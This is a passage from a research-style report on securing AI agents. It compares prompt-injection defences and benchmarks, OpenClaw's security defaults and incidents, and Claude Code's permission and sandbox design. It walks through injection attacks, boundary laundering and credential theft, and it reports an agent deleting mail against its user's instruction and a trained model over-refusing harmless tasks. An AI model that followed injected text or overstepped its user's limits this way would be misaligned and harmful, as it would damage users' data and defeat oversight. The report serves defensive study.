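| Map-reduce | An isolated model reads each document and returns a tightly restricted answer | Each file gets its own reader, which answers only whether the file is an invoice |
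| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another, without tools, reads untrusted text | The reader finds an email address, and the planner uses it without seeing it |
| Code-then-execute | The planner writes a complete program, which software then runs | CaMeL |
| Context-minimisation | Software removes the user's request from the context before the model answers | A customer cannot talk a sales agent into a discount |

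These designs give only partial protection. Under plan-then-execute, text hidden in a calendar entry can't add a recipient, but it can change the body of the email to the manager. Under map-reduce, an attacker can get a malicious file counted as an invoice, but gains little from that, since they could have sent a fake invoice instead.

### How CaMeL handles an edited address

Google DeepMind researchers presented CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL builds on the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, and corrects a flaw in it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, reproduces the paper's example of the flaw. A user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and adds that the meeting notes contain Bob's email address and the document's name.

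Suppose an attacker has edited the notes, replacing Bob's address with his own and adding an instruction for AI assistants to send the payroll file too.

An ordinary agent reads the notes in the same context as the request, so it may follow the added line. A dual LLM agent won't, because its planner never receives the notes and its reader has no tools. But the planner still relies on the reader to extract Bob's address from the notes. The reader returns the attacker's address instead, and the document goes to the attacker. The attacker has changed a value used by one step of the plan without changing the steps themselves.

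CaMeL records where each value came from and checks that record before a tool acts. It would handle the request roughly like this:

1. The planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but not the notes. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python. Simplified, the program might be:

```
notes = find_meeting_notes()
address = ask_reader("Find Bob's email address", notes)
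title = ask_reader("Find the document Bob requested", notes)
document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It attaches tags called capabilities to every value. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain, these record the value's sources and who may read it.

3. The reading model extracts an address and a title from the notes. The line about the payroll file achieves nothing, because this model can't call tools and the program has no step that sends that file.

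4. The interpreter marks the address and the title as derived from the notes. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which treats CaMeL mathematically, has a similar case in which an address extracted from an untrusted email remains untrusted.

5. Before sending the email, the interpreter runs a policy. This is a short function that receives the requested tool call, its arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny". One policy might accept only trusted recipients, and another might accept only people who already have permission to read the document. The attacker's address fails both, so the software blocks the email or asks the user to approve it.

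This works even if no one recognises the attack, and rephrasing the planted text doesn't help the attacker. Willison thought CaMeL was promising largely because it relies on established security engineering rather than on another AI model that tries to spot injections.

However, the policy can't distinguish accurate notes from false ones. Bob's real address would have come from the same file and carried the same tag, so the software would stop to ask about him too, unless the user had already listed him as trusted or the document's permissions named him. CaMeL narrows down what the user needs to check, but it still relies on her to notice whether the address on her screen is really Bob's.

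### What CaMeL leaves open

The attacker could also change the title in the notes, so that Bob receives the wrong document. If Bob has permission to read that document, neither policy would block this. CaMeL also treats whatever the user types as trusted. If she pastes in text from a hostile website, the planner will treat it as part of her request.

An attacker can sometimes influence which part of the planner's program runs. If the program forwards urgent emails to a manager and files the rest, a sender can get an email forwarded by making it look urgent. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this branch steering. They don't count it as a breach of CaMeL's guarantee, which is only that untrusted data cannot add actions the planner left out.

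Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. The DeepMind researchers acknowledge this burden and add that users may tire of approval requests. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking through such policies himself, and the clerk's company may have nobody able to write them.

#### Rules that span a whole job

A CaMeL policy checks one tool call at a time, so it can't easily express a requirement about the whole job. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that wants its agent to resolve or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes. An agent that stops early breaks this rule without making any forbidden call.

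Checking at the last moment can also waste work. The same agent might spend a long time analysing an alert and then try to disconnect a computer, only for the policy to block it for lack of approval. CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, translates the planner's program into a model of every path it could take and checks those paths before calling any tool. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT describes it to the planner, which tries to repair the program. CaMeLoT deliberately models loops cautiously, so it may reject some safe plans.

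#### Agents that use other agents

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when one agent gives work to another, even if CaMeL protects both. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents running on GPT-5.2, one to coordinate the work, one to read a database, and one to send messages. They asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, and planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' data to an outside address.

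CaMeL protected the first two agents, whose programs stayed the same with or without the planted instruction. The coordinator then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as its user's, so its planner read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the data. The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to the next.

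The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into an instruction and data. The receiving agent's planner sees only the instruction, and only the planner's program can use the data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains material from a tool.

### How much work CaMeL gives up

The CaMeL paper says that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, banking, Slack and travel settings. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with newer models in multi-agent systems.

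The test of usefulness covered five models and 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, in which a coordinating agent delegates professional work to four specialists. Protecting each agent with CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average. The two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, lost an average of 13.4 points. Multi-CaMeL lowered completion by a further 3.2 points across the five models, and by less than one point for the strongest two.

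In tests on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and zero with multi-CaMeL. The tests included 949 attacked tasks for each model and configuration.

The researchers ran all these tests without policies, because the results would have depended on which policies they chose. The figures therefore measure only the effect of separating planning from reading, which is half of CaMeL. Without policies, nothing would have stopped the agent from sending Bob's document to the edited address. Adding them would stop more attacks, but would probably also interrupt more legitimate work.

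CaMeL also needs a description of every tool's output format, because its planner has to write code for that output before seeing it. An ordinary agent can work out the format from the output itself. The researchers had to add these descriptions, which they consider a modest job that a developer does once for each set of tools.

### When the plan has to change

AgentDojo suits CaMeL because most of its tasks let an agent plan every step at the start. If the user says to pay the bill in a certain file, the agent can predict that it will read the file and then send money. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. It also found few harmless instructions in the material the agents read, so a defence could score well by ignoring all outside instructions. Real websites contain many useful instructions, such as a checkout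 page's request that the customer log in first.

The AgentDyn benchmark tests defences without these advantages. It has 60 tasks in shopping, managing code on GitHub, and daily life. Each requires the agent to revise its plan and to use at least one helpful instruction from someone other than the user. The tasks take about seven steps on average, twice as many as AgentDojo's. Combining the tasks with 28 attacks gives 560 test cases.

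These are some of the results, with GPT-4o as the underlying model except in the last two rows:

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting (marks untrusted text) | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| ProtectAI (filters suspected injections) | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Tool Filter (selects the tools at the start) | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
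| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DRIFT (plans first, then checks departures from the plan) | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| None, on Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | 6.2% | 11.9% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B (Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injection) | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |

CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. This makes its perfect security score meaningless, because an agent that can't complete tasks can't do much for an attacker either. Li and colleagues attribute the result to CaMeL's fixed program. For example, a program written before the planner has seen the checkout page may not include a step for logging in.

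CaMeL may still be useful in practice, because most people's work probably falls somewhere between the two benchmarks. Every AgentDyn task requires the agent to change its plan, while hardly any AgentDojo task does. The clerk's request to answer suppliers about late payments involves fairly predictable steps, for example, but "sort out the problem with this order" could require almost any action.

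The agents kept stopping to ask the user for confirmation, so the researchers also told them to finish without asking. This removed a safeguard that both CaMeL and the Rule of Two rely on in doubtful cases. Confirmation alone wouldn't have given CaMeL a new plan, but it could have helped designs that allow some departures from the plan.

DRIFT is one such design. With three commercial models, it held the attack success rate to about 3% or less. When there was no attack, the models completed 30% to 37% of tasks with DRIFT, compared with 52% to 60% without a defence. That is a large loss of usefulness, but the results suggest that a design can keep some of the protection of a plan without following the plan rigidly.

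CaMeLoT and multi-CaMeL don't solve this problem. CaMeLoT can have a program repaired only before it runs, and multi-CaMeL still depends on instructions that the coordinating agent wrote before it saw the data.

Vague requests also give attackers more opportunity. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared requests that specify an action and its details, those that specify only the action, and those that tell the agent to do whatever a document asks. Attacks succeeded much more often against the last group. When a user has asked an agent to follow the instructions in an email, the agent has little basis for deciding that one of them is hostile. Agents therefore most need protection on these tasks, which are also the ones where CaMeL's kind of protection is hardest to use.

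### Training the model to resist

The alternative is to train the model to follow its user and disregard instructions from elsewhere. The deployer then doesn't have to write policies or set a plan in advance, so the agent can still adapt to what it reads. In the table above, Meta SecAlign completed 55% of tasks when not under attack, the same share as GPT-4o with spotlighting, and attacks on it succeeded about a third as often. Li and colleagues conclude that training may be the more practical defence.

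The evidence that the training made SecAlign safer is weaker. Attacks on SecAlign succeeded 9.0% of the time, compared with 11.9% for the model it was trained from. That original model completed only a tenth of its users' tasks, so it may also have been too weak to carry out some of the attackers' instructions.

The standard attacks succeed much less often against newer models. When Peters-Gill and colleagues tested models without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 1.5% against Claude Fable 5. None of the 949 attempts against GPT-5.5 succeeded. Adding CaMeL to an agent running on GPT-5.5 would have reduced the number of tasks it completed without improving its security score, so a deployer who looked only at these numbers would have good reason to leave CaMeL out.

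Li and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's score doesn't show general resistance, because stronger attacks that adapt to the model might succeed. Developers have probably also trained newer models on well-known attacks, so the researchers used older models in their main comparison. They admit that AgentDyn's attacks are weak against the latest models.

Ma and colleagues showed that testing with a fixed set of attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is. Their software, AutoDojo, rewrites an injection repeatedly, guided only by which versions worked. PIGuard, a filter that detects injections, had blocked every standard attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the rewritten attacks succeeded. Of five defences that had nearly stopped the standard attacks on that agent, only Progent, which restricts the agent's tools, withstood the rewritten ones. But Progent can also hinder an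 agent's legitimate work. With Progent in place, an agent running GPT-4o completed only 6.7% of AgentDyn's tasks.

Even a low success rate can give a persistent attacker good odds. If each of 200 emails independently had a 1.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 95%. The confidence interval for GPT-5.5 extends to 0.4%, and at that rate the chance would still be about 55%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that resists one email will probably resist similar ones, but an attacker can learn from failures, as AutoDojo does. For this reason, Willison regards a filter that catches 95% of attacks as a failure by the standards of web security.

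Training can also make a model too cautious. Claude Fable 5 frequently refused harmless tasks in the multi-agent tests. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that it recognised features of an attack benchmark, so it may refuse less often in ordinary use.

A deployer can combine training with enforced limits. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, advises security teams to verify whom an agent is acting for and keep its tasks within permitted bounds. The clerk's company could use a model that resists most injections and also restrict outgoing mail to the company's forty suppliers. The agent wouldn't have to follow a fixed plan, so it could still deal with an unexpected question from a supplier. An agent that finds new suppliers and writes to them would be harder to protect, because nobody could list the recipients in advance.

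## OpenClaw: what its documentation advised and what users did

OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's mail, is a useful case for comparing published security advice with how people ran an agent. Its maintainers wrote a frank security page early on and have since changed the advice and the default settings. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian software engineer, launched the agent in late 2025 as Clawdbot. It became Moltbot and then OpenClaw in January 2026, and by late February it had more than 200,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Stars are bookmarks, so the count reflects interest rather than installations.

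### The parts of OpenClaw

People run OpenClaw on their own computers or on rented servers. Its central component is the gateway, a program that runs continuously, receives messages, keeps track of conversations and passes requests to the agent. Anyone who controls the gateway can use everything the agent can reach.

Users give OpenClaw jobs by messaging it, much as they would text a colleague. It works with more than twenty messaging channels, including WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. Other people can also message the agent if they know how to reach it.

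The agent keeps notes between conversations in text files it can edit, such as MEMORY.md. Deng and colleagues planted a false rule in an agent's memory, and the agent kept refusing a harmless request in later sessions. OpenClaw's security policy excludes reports of attacks that require write access to these files, but the agent has that access, so an attacker may only need to persuade it to save a note.

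Scheduled jobs keep running after the chat that created them has ended, so the agent can act while its user is asleep. It can also run shell commands, the typed commands that control a computer. Without a sandbox, it can do nearly anything on the machine that its user can.

Skills are folders of instructions, sometimes with programs attached, that tell the agent how to do a particular kind of task. Users can download them from a marketplace called ClawHub. Plugins also extend OpenClaw, but they run inside the gateway.

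Connecting a mailbox to all this gives one agent every part of Willison's lethal trifecta, and a command line as well.

### What the maintainers advised

OpenClaw's *Security* (2026), as it stood on 15 January, called running an agent with shell access "spicy" and said that no setup was perfectly secure. It told users to decide first who could talk to the agent, then where the agent could act, and to consider the model last, on the assumption that someone would manipulate it. The NCSC's David C had recommended much the same a month earlier, and the Five Eyes guide followed three and a half months later.

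The documentation's specific advice was also good. It recommended pairing, in which OpenClaw sends unknown senders a short code and ignores their messages until the owner approves the sender. The gateway should accept connections only from the computer it runs on, and users should never expose it to the public internet without authentication. The documentation also advised running sensitive tools in a sandbox and keeping passwords and keys out of the agent's reach. Users should install plugins only from sources they trusted, pin the exact version and read the code first. The page gave no advice on skills.

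The maintainers included one of their own security failures in the documentation. On the project's first day, a friendly tester asked the agent to list the files in its owner's home directory, and the agent posted the whole list to a group chat.

The documentation also suggested adding security rules to the agent's prompt, including "When in doubt, ask before acting". This is an instructed limit, and the January page didn't explain how weak such limits are. By May, OpenClaw's security page described rules in the prompt as "soft guidance only" and said that hard enforcement came from tool restrictions, command approvals, sandboxing and allow lists.

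The May page was much longer. In it, the maintainers told users to treat skill folders as trusted code and to start with the smallest access that worked. They also recommended having a separate agent without tools read untrusted material and pass a summary to the main agent. This resembles the dual LLM pattern but is weaker, because the main agent still reads the summary. Users could also run a command that audited their settings, or paste in a restrictive configuration from the section headed "Hardened baseline in 60 seconds".

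### What a new user received

The defaults followed some of this advice and departed from the rest:

| Setting | Advice | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Messages from strangers | Require pairing or an allow list | Pairing on most channels |
| Network access | Accept only local connections | Local only on an ordinary installation, but container images accept outside connections |
| Gateway authentication | Always set a token or password | In January, the setup wizard created a token, but users who skipped the wizard had none; by May, the gateway refused connections without authentication |
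| Sandbox | Use one for sensitive tools | Off |
| Available tools | Start with the smallest access that works | Broad coding and system tools until early March, when new local installations began with a "messaging" set |
| Command approval | Prefer an allow list | No approval, from early April |
| Plugin installation | Use trusted sources and inspect the code | A scan blocked seriously dangerous code from about the end of March; by late October, there was no built-in blocking |

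OpenClaw's protection against strangers was strong from the start and became stronger. Its limits on what the agent could do were weaker, and the maintainers tightened some and loosened others. In early March, OpenClaw (2026) stopped giving new local installations broad coding and system tools unless the user configured them. A month later, OpenClaw (2026) made "YOLO mode" the default for shell commands outside a sandbox, so an agent with the command tool could run them without asking.

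Users could choose a stricter setting. As of June, OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* lists five modes: refuse all commands, run only those on an allow list, ask about any that aren't on the list, send those to an automatic reviewer first, or run everything. The maintainers recommend allow lists where possible, even though their default is to run everything. When OpenClaw is set to run everything ("YOLO mode") and starts Claude's command-line agent, it also turns off that agent's permission prompts.

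OpenClaw's sandboxing has a confusing middle option called "non-main". *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* explains that this option sandboxes only secondary sessions, such as group chats. Commands from the user's main conversation still run directly on the computer. This is sensible if the user is mainly worried about other people's messages, but it doesn't contain mistakes the agent makes while doing the user's own work.

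Upgrades can also change the defaults for existing users. According to OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*, as of late October, an agent with the messaging tool can by default take a request in one chat service and post to another. Users who had not changed the setting got this default when they upgraded. They would have had to reread the documentation to know that their agent had a new way to send data out.

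### Exposed gateways

By default, other computers couldn't directly reach the gateway on an ordinary installation. Users could expose it by changing the network setting or by putting a reverse proxy in front of it. A reverse proxy is a program that accepts connections from the internet and passes them to another program, in this case on the same machine. A carelessly configured proxy can make a stranger's connection look local, and in January a gateway without a token trusted every local connection. By May, a gateway with authentication off rejected local connections that showed signs of having come through a proxy.

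Container images, which package the software with everything it needs to run, are an exception. The October version of OpenClaw's *Security* describes their exposed setting as deliberate and tells users to pair it with authentication. Someone who installs OpenClaw this way can have a reachable gateway without choosing to expose it.

OpenClaw's documentation explains how a gateway could become exposed, but not how many users exposed one. An internet scan can count the gateways that respond, but that number alone doesn't show how many people ignored the advice, because some of those gateways will require a token and some will be containers with their original settings. A researcher would also have to record whether each gateway allowed access without authentication and how its owner had installed it. The date matters too, because a gateway that responded in January may have had no authentication,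 while a new installation in May required it.

OpenClaw (2026) lists "Public Internet Exposure" as out of scope in its security policy, along with any use that the documentation recommends against. This is a reasonable way to sort bug reports, since an owner who exposes an unprotected gateway to the internet hasn't found a fault in the code, but the exposure is just as dangerous for the owner.

### Malicious skills

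Ying and colleagues report that attackers uploaded malicious skills to ClawHub. Some contained hidden prompt injections and others ordinary malware, and installing them could make a user's device part of a botnet, a network of machines under an attacker's control. The researchers blame the marketplace's unregulated growth and lack of rigorous checks before publication. They don't say how many skills were malicious or how many people installed one.

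Deng and colleagues cite an audit by Liu and colleagues that found security vulnerabilities in about 26% of community-contributed tools for agents. The audit wasn't limited to OpenClaw. A vulnerability can be an honest mistake, such as careless handling of a password, so the figure doesn't mean that a quarter of skills were malicious.

In a separate demonstration, Deng and colleagues gave an OpenClaw agent a malicious skill that silently replaced a legitimate function. An ordinary user request then produced output that the attacker controlled, and the user would have had no obvious reason to suspect the skill.

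Reading a skill before installing it would catch some of these attacks, but many users can't judge code, and even a programmer might miss an instruction buried in a long text file. Automated scanners can look for known dangerous code, but they can miss instructions written in ordinary English, such as a sentence telling the agent to upload a configuration file.

At the end of March, OpenClaw (2026) began blocking installations that failed its scan by default. The scan covered plugins and some of the additional software that skills require, but users downloaded the skills themselves from ClawHub through a separate process. By late October, the maintainers had removed the built-in blocking and let users supply their own program to allow, warn about or block an installation, though few ordinary users are likely to write one.

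The October page also lists ClawHub packages as a trusted source for plugins, while a new source elsewhere triggers a warning. ClawHub can mark a release as suspicious and make the user type its name before continuing. But the defaults do little to encourage a user who has read about the malicious skills and wants to avoid the marketplace.

### A flaw that careful users couldn't avoid

Some of the danger came from flaws in OpenClaw itself rather than from users' settings. One such flaw is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-25253. In the attack Ying and colleagues describe, the attacker sends the victim a link that makes the victim's browser connect to the attacker's gateway. The browser hands over the victim's authentication token, which the attacker can use to run commands on the victim's machine.

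Ying and colleagues trace the flaw to the gateway's relaxed treatment of local connections. Setting a token, as the maintainers advised, would not have prevented this attack, because the link stole the token. A user could have avoided clicking the link, but couldn't have been expected to know that a link could steal a token.

This kind of flaw has to be fixed in the software. The browser page must not send its token to an unfamiliar gateway until the user has confirmed the address. Users then need to install the fixed version, and changing the old token is prudent in case someone has already copied it. On 23 February, OpenClaw (2026) added an automatic updater but left it off by default, so people who didn't follow the project's news could keep running an old version with known flaws.

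### How the agent lost Yue's instruction

Nobody attacked Yue's agent, but her mail was still at risk. On 22 February, the agent deleted more than 200 emails even though she had told it to suggest deletions and wait, according to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026). Willison describes her screenshots, in which the agent labelled one command "Nuclear option". The command was meant to trash all inbox mail from before 15 February that wasn't on a list of mail to keep. HackerNoon's *Your agent doesnt need to be malicious to ruin your day* adds that the agent kept looping through her accounts while she typed orders to stop.

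Yue suspected that compaction had removed her instruction to ask first. The instruction was one sentence near the beginning, and each search of a large inbox would have added more text to condense. A summary can easily keep the goal of clearing out the inbox but omit the instruction to ask. The agent then continues from the summary with no sign that anything is missing, and it can still delete emails.

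Yue couldn't have found this problem in the test inbox if it was too small to trigger compaction. The agent's weeks of good behaviour there were evidence of how it handled short jobs, but not of how it would handle the long job Yue was about to give it.

If she had put the rule in a file that the harness adds to every request, it would have survived compaction, but the model could still have disregarded it. Ying and colleagues give the lost instruction as "Do not delete any emails", but the message in the press reports allowed deletion once she had approved it.

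An enforced approval step would have been safer than either wording, but setting one up takes some care. The agent deleted mail with the same command-line program it used to search, so an allow list naming only the program would have allowed both. OpenClaw's June documentation explains how to also restrict the arguments, so that searching is allowed and anything else needs approval. Requiring approval for every command would be simpler, but might have led her to approve them without reading. A sandbox wouldn't have protected mail on a server that the agent could still log in to.

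About two days after the incident, OpenClaw (2026) expanded the list of messages that stop a run. The new phrases included "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", and the release notes gave "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" as an example. The notes don't mention Yue, but the additions closely resemble her messages. Her other attempt, "Stop don't do anything", isn't among the listed phrases, and a phrase still stops a run only when it is the whole message.

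This is an improvement because the software recognises the phrase itself, so the agent cannot choose to ignore it. However, it helps only after the user has noticed something going wrong. The same April release that introduced YOLO mode as the default made such problems slightly harder to spot, because users were no longer told when compaction had begun unless they asked to be.

### Choices and defaults

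Users' choices probably mattered more than defaults in determining who could reach an agent, because on an ordinary installation people had to open the gateway themselves, and they had clear warnings against it. Defaults probably mattered more for how much damage an agent could do once something had gone wrong. A person who installed OpenClaw in May and never opened the security page was running it without a sandbox, and if they turned on the command tool, it ran commands without requiring approval. They hadn't followed the advice, but they may never have decided whether to follow it.

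The maintainers have a case for these defaults. In OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, as of September, they assume that each gateway serves one person or a team whose members trust each other. They describe running commands without approval as "intentional UX" (user experience). Someone who installs an assistant to operate their computer would presumably approve most of its commands anyway.

Trusting the user doesn't make the material the agent reads trustworthy. The maintainers' May page warned that indirect injection is possible even when nobody else can message the agent. Because they already assume that the model can be manipulated, they close reports that show a successful prompt injection but no way around an enforced control. I would find that position easier to accept if the defaults enforced more controls. Yue's case poses another problem for the maintainers, since she was the trusted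 user and the agent still acted against her wishes.

In October, the maintainers told users who ran OpenClaw on its defaults that they were "in good shape". Their hardened baseline from May suggests a more cautious view, since it blocks shell commands and file tools and leaves users to turn tools back on for agents they trust. Pasting it in may take only a minute, but the restricted agent can't do much of what attracted people to OpenClaw, so some users will have rejected the baseline.

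The April release changed OpenClaw's defaults. If someone had recorded the settings of people who installed it just before and just after that release, the difference would indicate how many users kept the defaults they were given. The release notes list only the default settings, so the judgement here is based on what users had to do to be safe.

OpenClaw's maintainers wrote in January that they might add a single switch to make an agent read-only. In late October, users still had to do this by combining a sandbox setting with lists of permitted and forbidden tools.

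## Permission prompts in coding agents

The Five Eyes agencies and Meta both recommend human approval for an agent's riskier actions. Coding agents show how that advice works in daily use, because they ask for approval constantly and Anthropic has published figures on how people respond to its own coding agent, Claude Code. Outsiders can't check most of these figures, and Anthropic published some of them to justify changing the product's default.

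### How Claude Code asks, and how to stop it

In Manual mode, described in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code can read a project's files without asking, but it needs the programmer's approval for most actions that edit files, run shell commands or use the network. A few harmless commands, such as `echo`, which prints text, run without a prompt.

The programmer can reduce the prompts by saving allow rules. A rule for a code formatter is narrow, but a rule for `python` permits nearly everything, because a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere. She can also turn off all the prompts by starting the agent with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations.

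According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a downloaded project cannot turn off a user's permission prompts. If its settings file selects the mode without prompts, Claude Code uses Manual mode instead. Otherwise, an attacker could publish a project that turns off prompts for anyone who opens it. But Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three flaws, reported between mid-2025 and January 2026, that for a while let attackers run code before the user had agreed to anything.

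Codex has separate settings for permission prompts and sandboxing. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), an experiment that compared the two products, ran Claude Code with the flag above and Codex with `-a never`, which turns off the prompts, and `-s workspace-write`, which keeps a sandbox around the project. Both agents worked without asking for permission, but only Codex's settings included a sandbox.

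### How often people say yes

Users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). By August, Anthropic put the figure at 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) and suggested that many users were approving by reflex.

The approval rate alone can't show that. If one command in a thousand is harmful, a perfectly attentive programmer would approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of Claude's plans and 3% of individual requests, which suggests that they review plans more carefully. But a programmer might reject a plan just because she prefers another approach, and she has less reason to have a preference about a command that lists files.

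The rate also leaves out everyone who has stopped the prompts from appearing. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts bypassed. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand, and many of these rules were broad ones like `python`. About 62% of users had bypassed prompts at some point or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command.

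An experiment that Anthropic paid for is better evidence of inattention. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other prompts.

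The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so programmers may well be more careful with their own code. The low stakes are a weaker reason to doubt the decline over a session. Although the decline compares different testers, since each saw only one planted command, the stakes were equally low for all of them.

### What a thousand prompts let through

A reviewer who catches most harmful actions can still be likely to miss one eventually. Suppose that 1 action in 1,000 is harmful and that the reviewer misses 30% of the harmful ones. The chance that any given prompt lets a harmful action through is 0.001 × 0.3, or 0.0003. Over 1,000 prompts, the chance that at least one gets through is

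1 − (1 − 0.0003)^1000 ≈ 26%

The rate of harmful actions and the 30% are both invented. The rows of the table differ in the number of prompts and the miss rate. The last three rows use the testers' result, auto mode's result on the same commands, and no review, respectively.

| Case | Prompts | Harmful actions missed | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 30% | 26% |
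| Fewer prompts | 160 | 30% | 4.7% |
| Better attention | 1,000 | 10% | 9.5% |
| Both | 160 | 10% | 1.6% |
| Anthropic's testers | 1,000 | 86.4% | 58% |
| Auto mode, same commands | 1,000 | 11% | 10% |
| Everything approved | 1,000 | 100% | 63% |

If real users were as inattentive as the testers, a thousand prompts would lower their risk only from 63% with prompts off to 58%.

The row for fewer prompts is optimistic because it assumes that the 840 actions that no longer need approval can do no harm. If they were all harmless to begin with, the one harmful action is among the remaining 160, and the reviewer still has about a 26% chance of missing it. Removing harmless prompts then helps only if the reviewer reads the others more carefully. There is some reason to expect this, because the testers did worse as a session went on.

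The formula also treats each miss as independent, but a tired reviewer is more likely to miss several in a row. At the same average miss rate, this clustering makes a thousand reviews with no misses somewhat more likely, and it means more misses when they do occur.

An agent that asked only about high-impact actions would interrupt its user much less than Manual mode does. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that 0.8% of a sample of nearly a million tool calls made through the company's public API appeared irreversible. Asking only about those would produce about 8 prompts per 1,000 calls. However, Claude classified the calls, and the sample covers many kinds of agent, so the share for coding agents could be quite different.

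### Sandboxing instead of asking

The "fewer prompts" row uses a real figure from Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which reports that a sandbox for shell commands, added to Claude Code in October 2025, reduced prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. Claude Code runs commands inside the sandbox without prompting the user, and prompts them if a command tries to access anything outside it.

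The sandbox restricts both file and network access, and it needs both restrictions. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out any secret it can read, and one with unrestricted file access could change something outside the sandbox to gain network access. By default, commands can change files only in the folder where the user started the agent, and they reach the internet through a separate program that checks each destination.

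A sandbox comes closer than an allow rule to making unprompted actions harmless, because its restrictions also apply to any program that a command starts. The agent can still ruin the files it is working on, however. Anthropic calls sandboxes "high-maintenance", since users must configure each new capability and anything that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Frequent reconfiguration gives programmers a reason to switch the sandbox off. The 84% figure comes from Anthropic's staff using their own company's product, so it may not carry over to other workplaces.

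A sandbox can stop attacks that approval prompts are unlikely to catch. In a controlled phishing exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed a colleague and persuaded them to paste a prompt into Claude Code. Along with ordinary setup steps, the prompt included instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times. Because the instructions came from the user, checking the agent's actions against the user's wishes would have found nothing wrong. A sandbox that kept the credentials out of reach or blocked the outgoing request would have stopped the theft.

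A sandbox can still leak data through the connections it allows. Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The machine had to allow traffic to Anthropic's servers. An outside researcher showed that a planted file could make the agent upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on those servers. Anthropic now blocks requests that carry any account key other than the user's.

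Cowork has the virtual machine partly because its users include office workers. Anthropic doesn't expect them to be able to tell what a command does, as a programmer usually can, so they might read every permission prompt carefully and still not know how to answer.

### Letting a classifier decide

Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, keeps the approval step but gives it to a second model, the classifier. An action goes through these stages:

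1. Actions that only read files go ahead, as do those covered by the user's narrow allow rules. Claude Code sets aside broad rules, such as the one for `python`.
2. File edits inside the project also go ahead, because programmers can usually review and undo them.
3. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands and web requests. Its first pass is quick and errs on the side of blocking. If that pass flags an action, a slower one reasons about it and makes the decision.
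4. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the text that tools return. The agent's explanations therefore can't lead it to approve an action, though a polished one might persuade a person. Most injected text never reaches the classifier either.

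How much auto mode misses depends heavily on the test:

| Test | Source of the figure | Missed |
|---|---|---:|
| 52 real cases in which Claude overstepped | Anthropic | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Anthropic | 5.7% |
| 1,053 planted dangerous commands | Anthropic | 11% |
| Deliberately ambiguous requests | Ji and colleagues | 81% |

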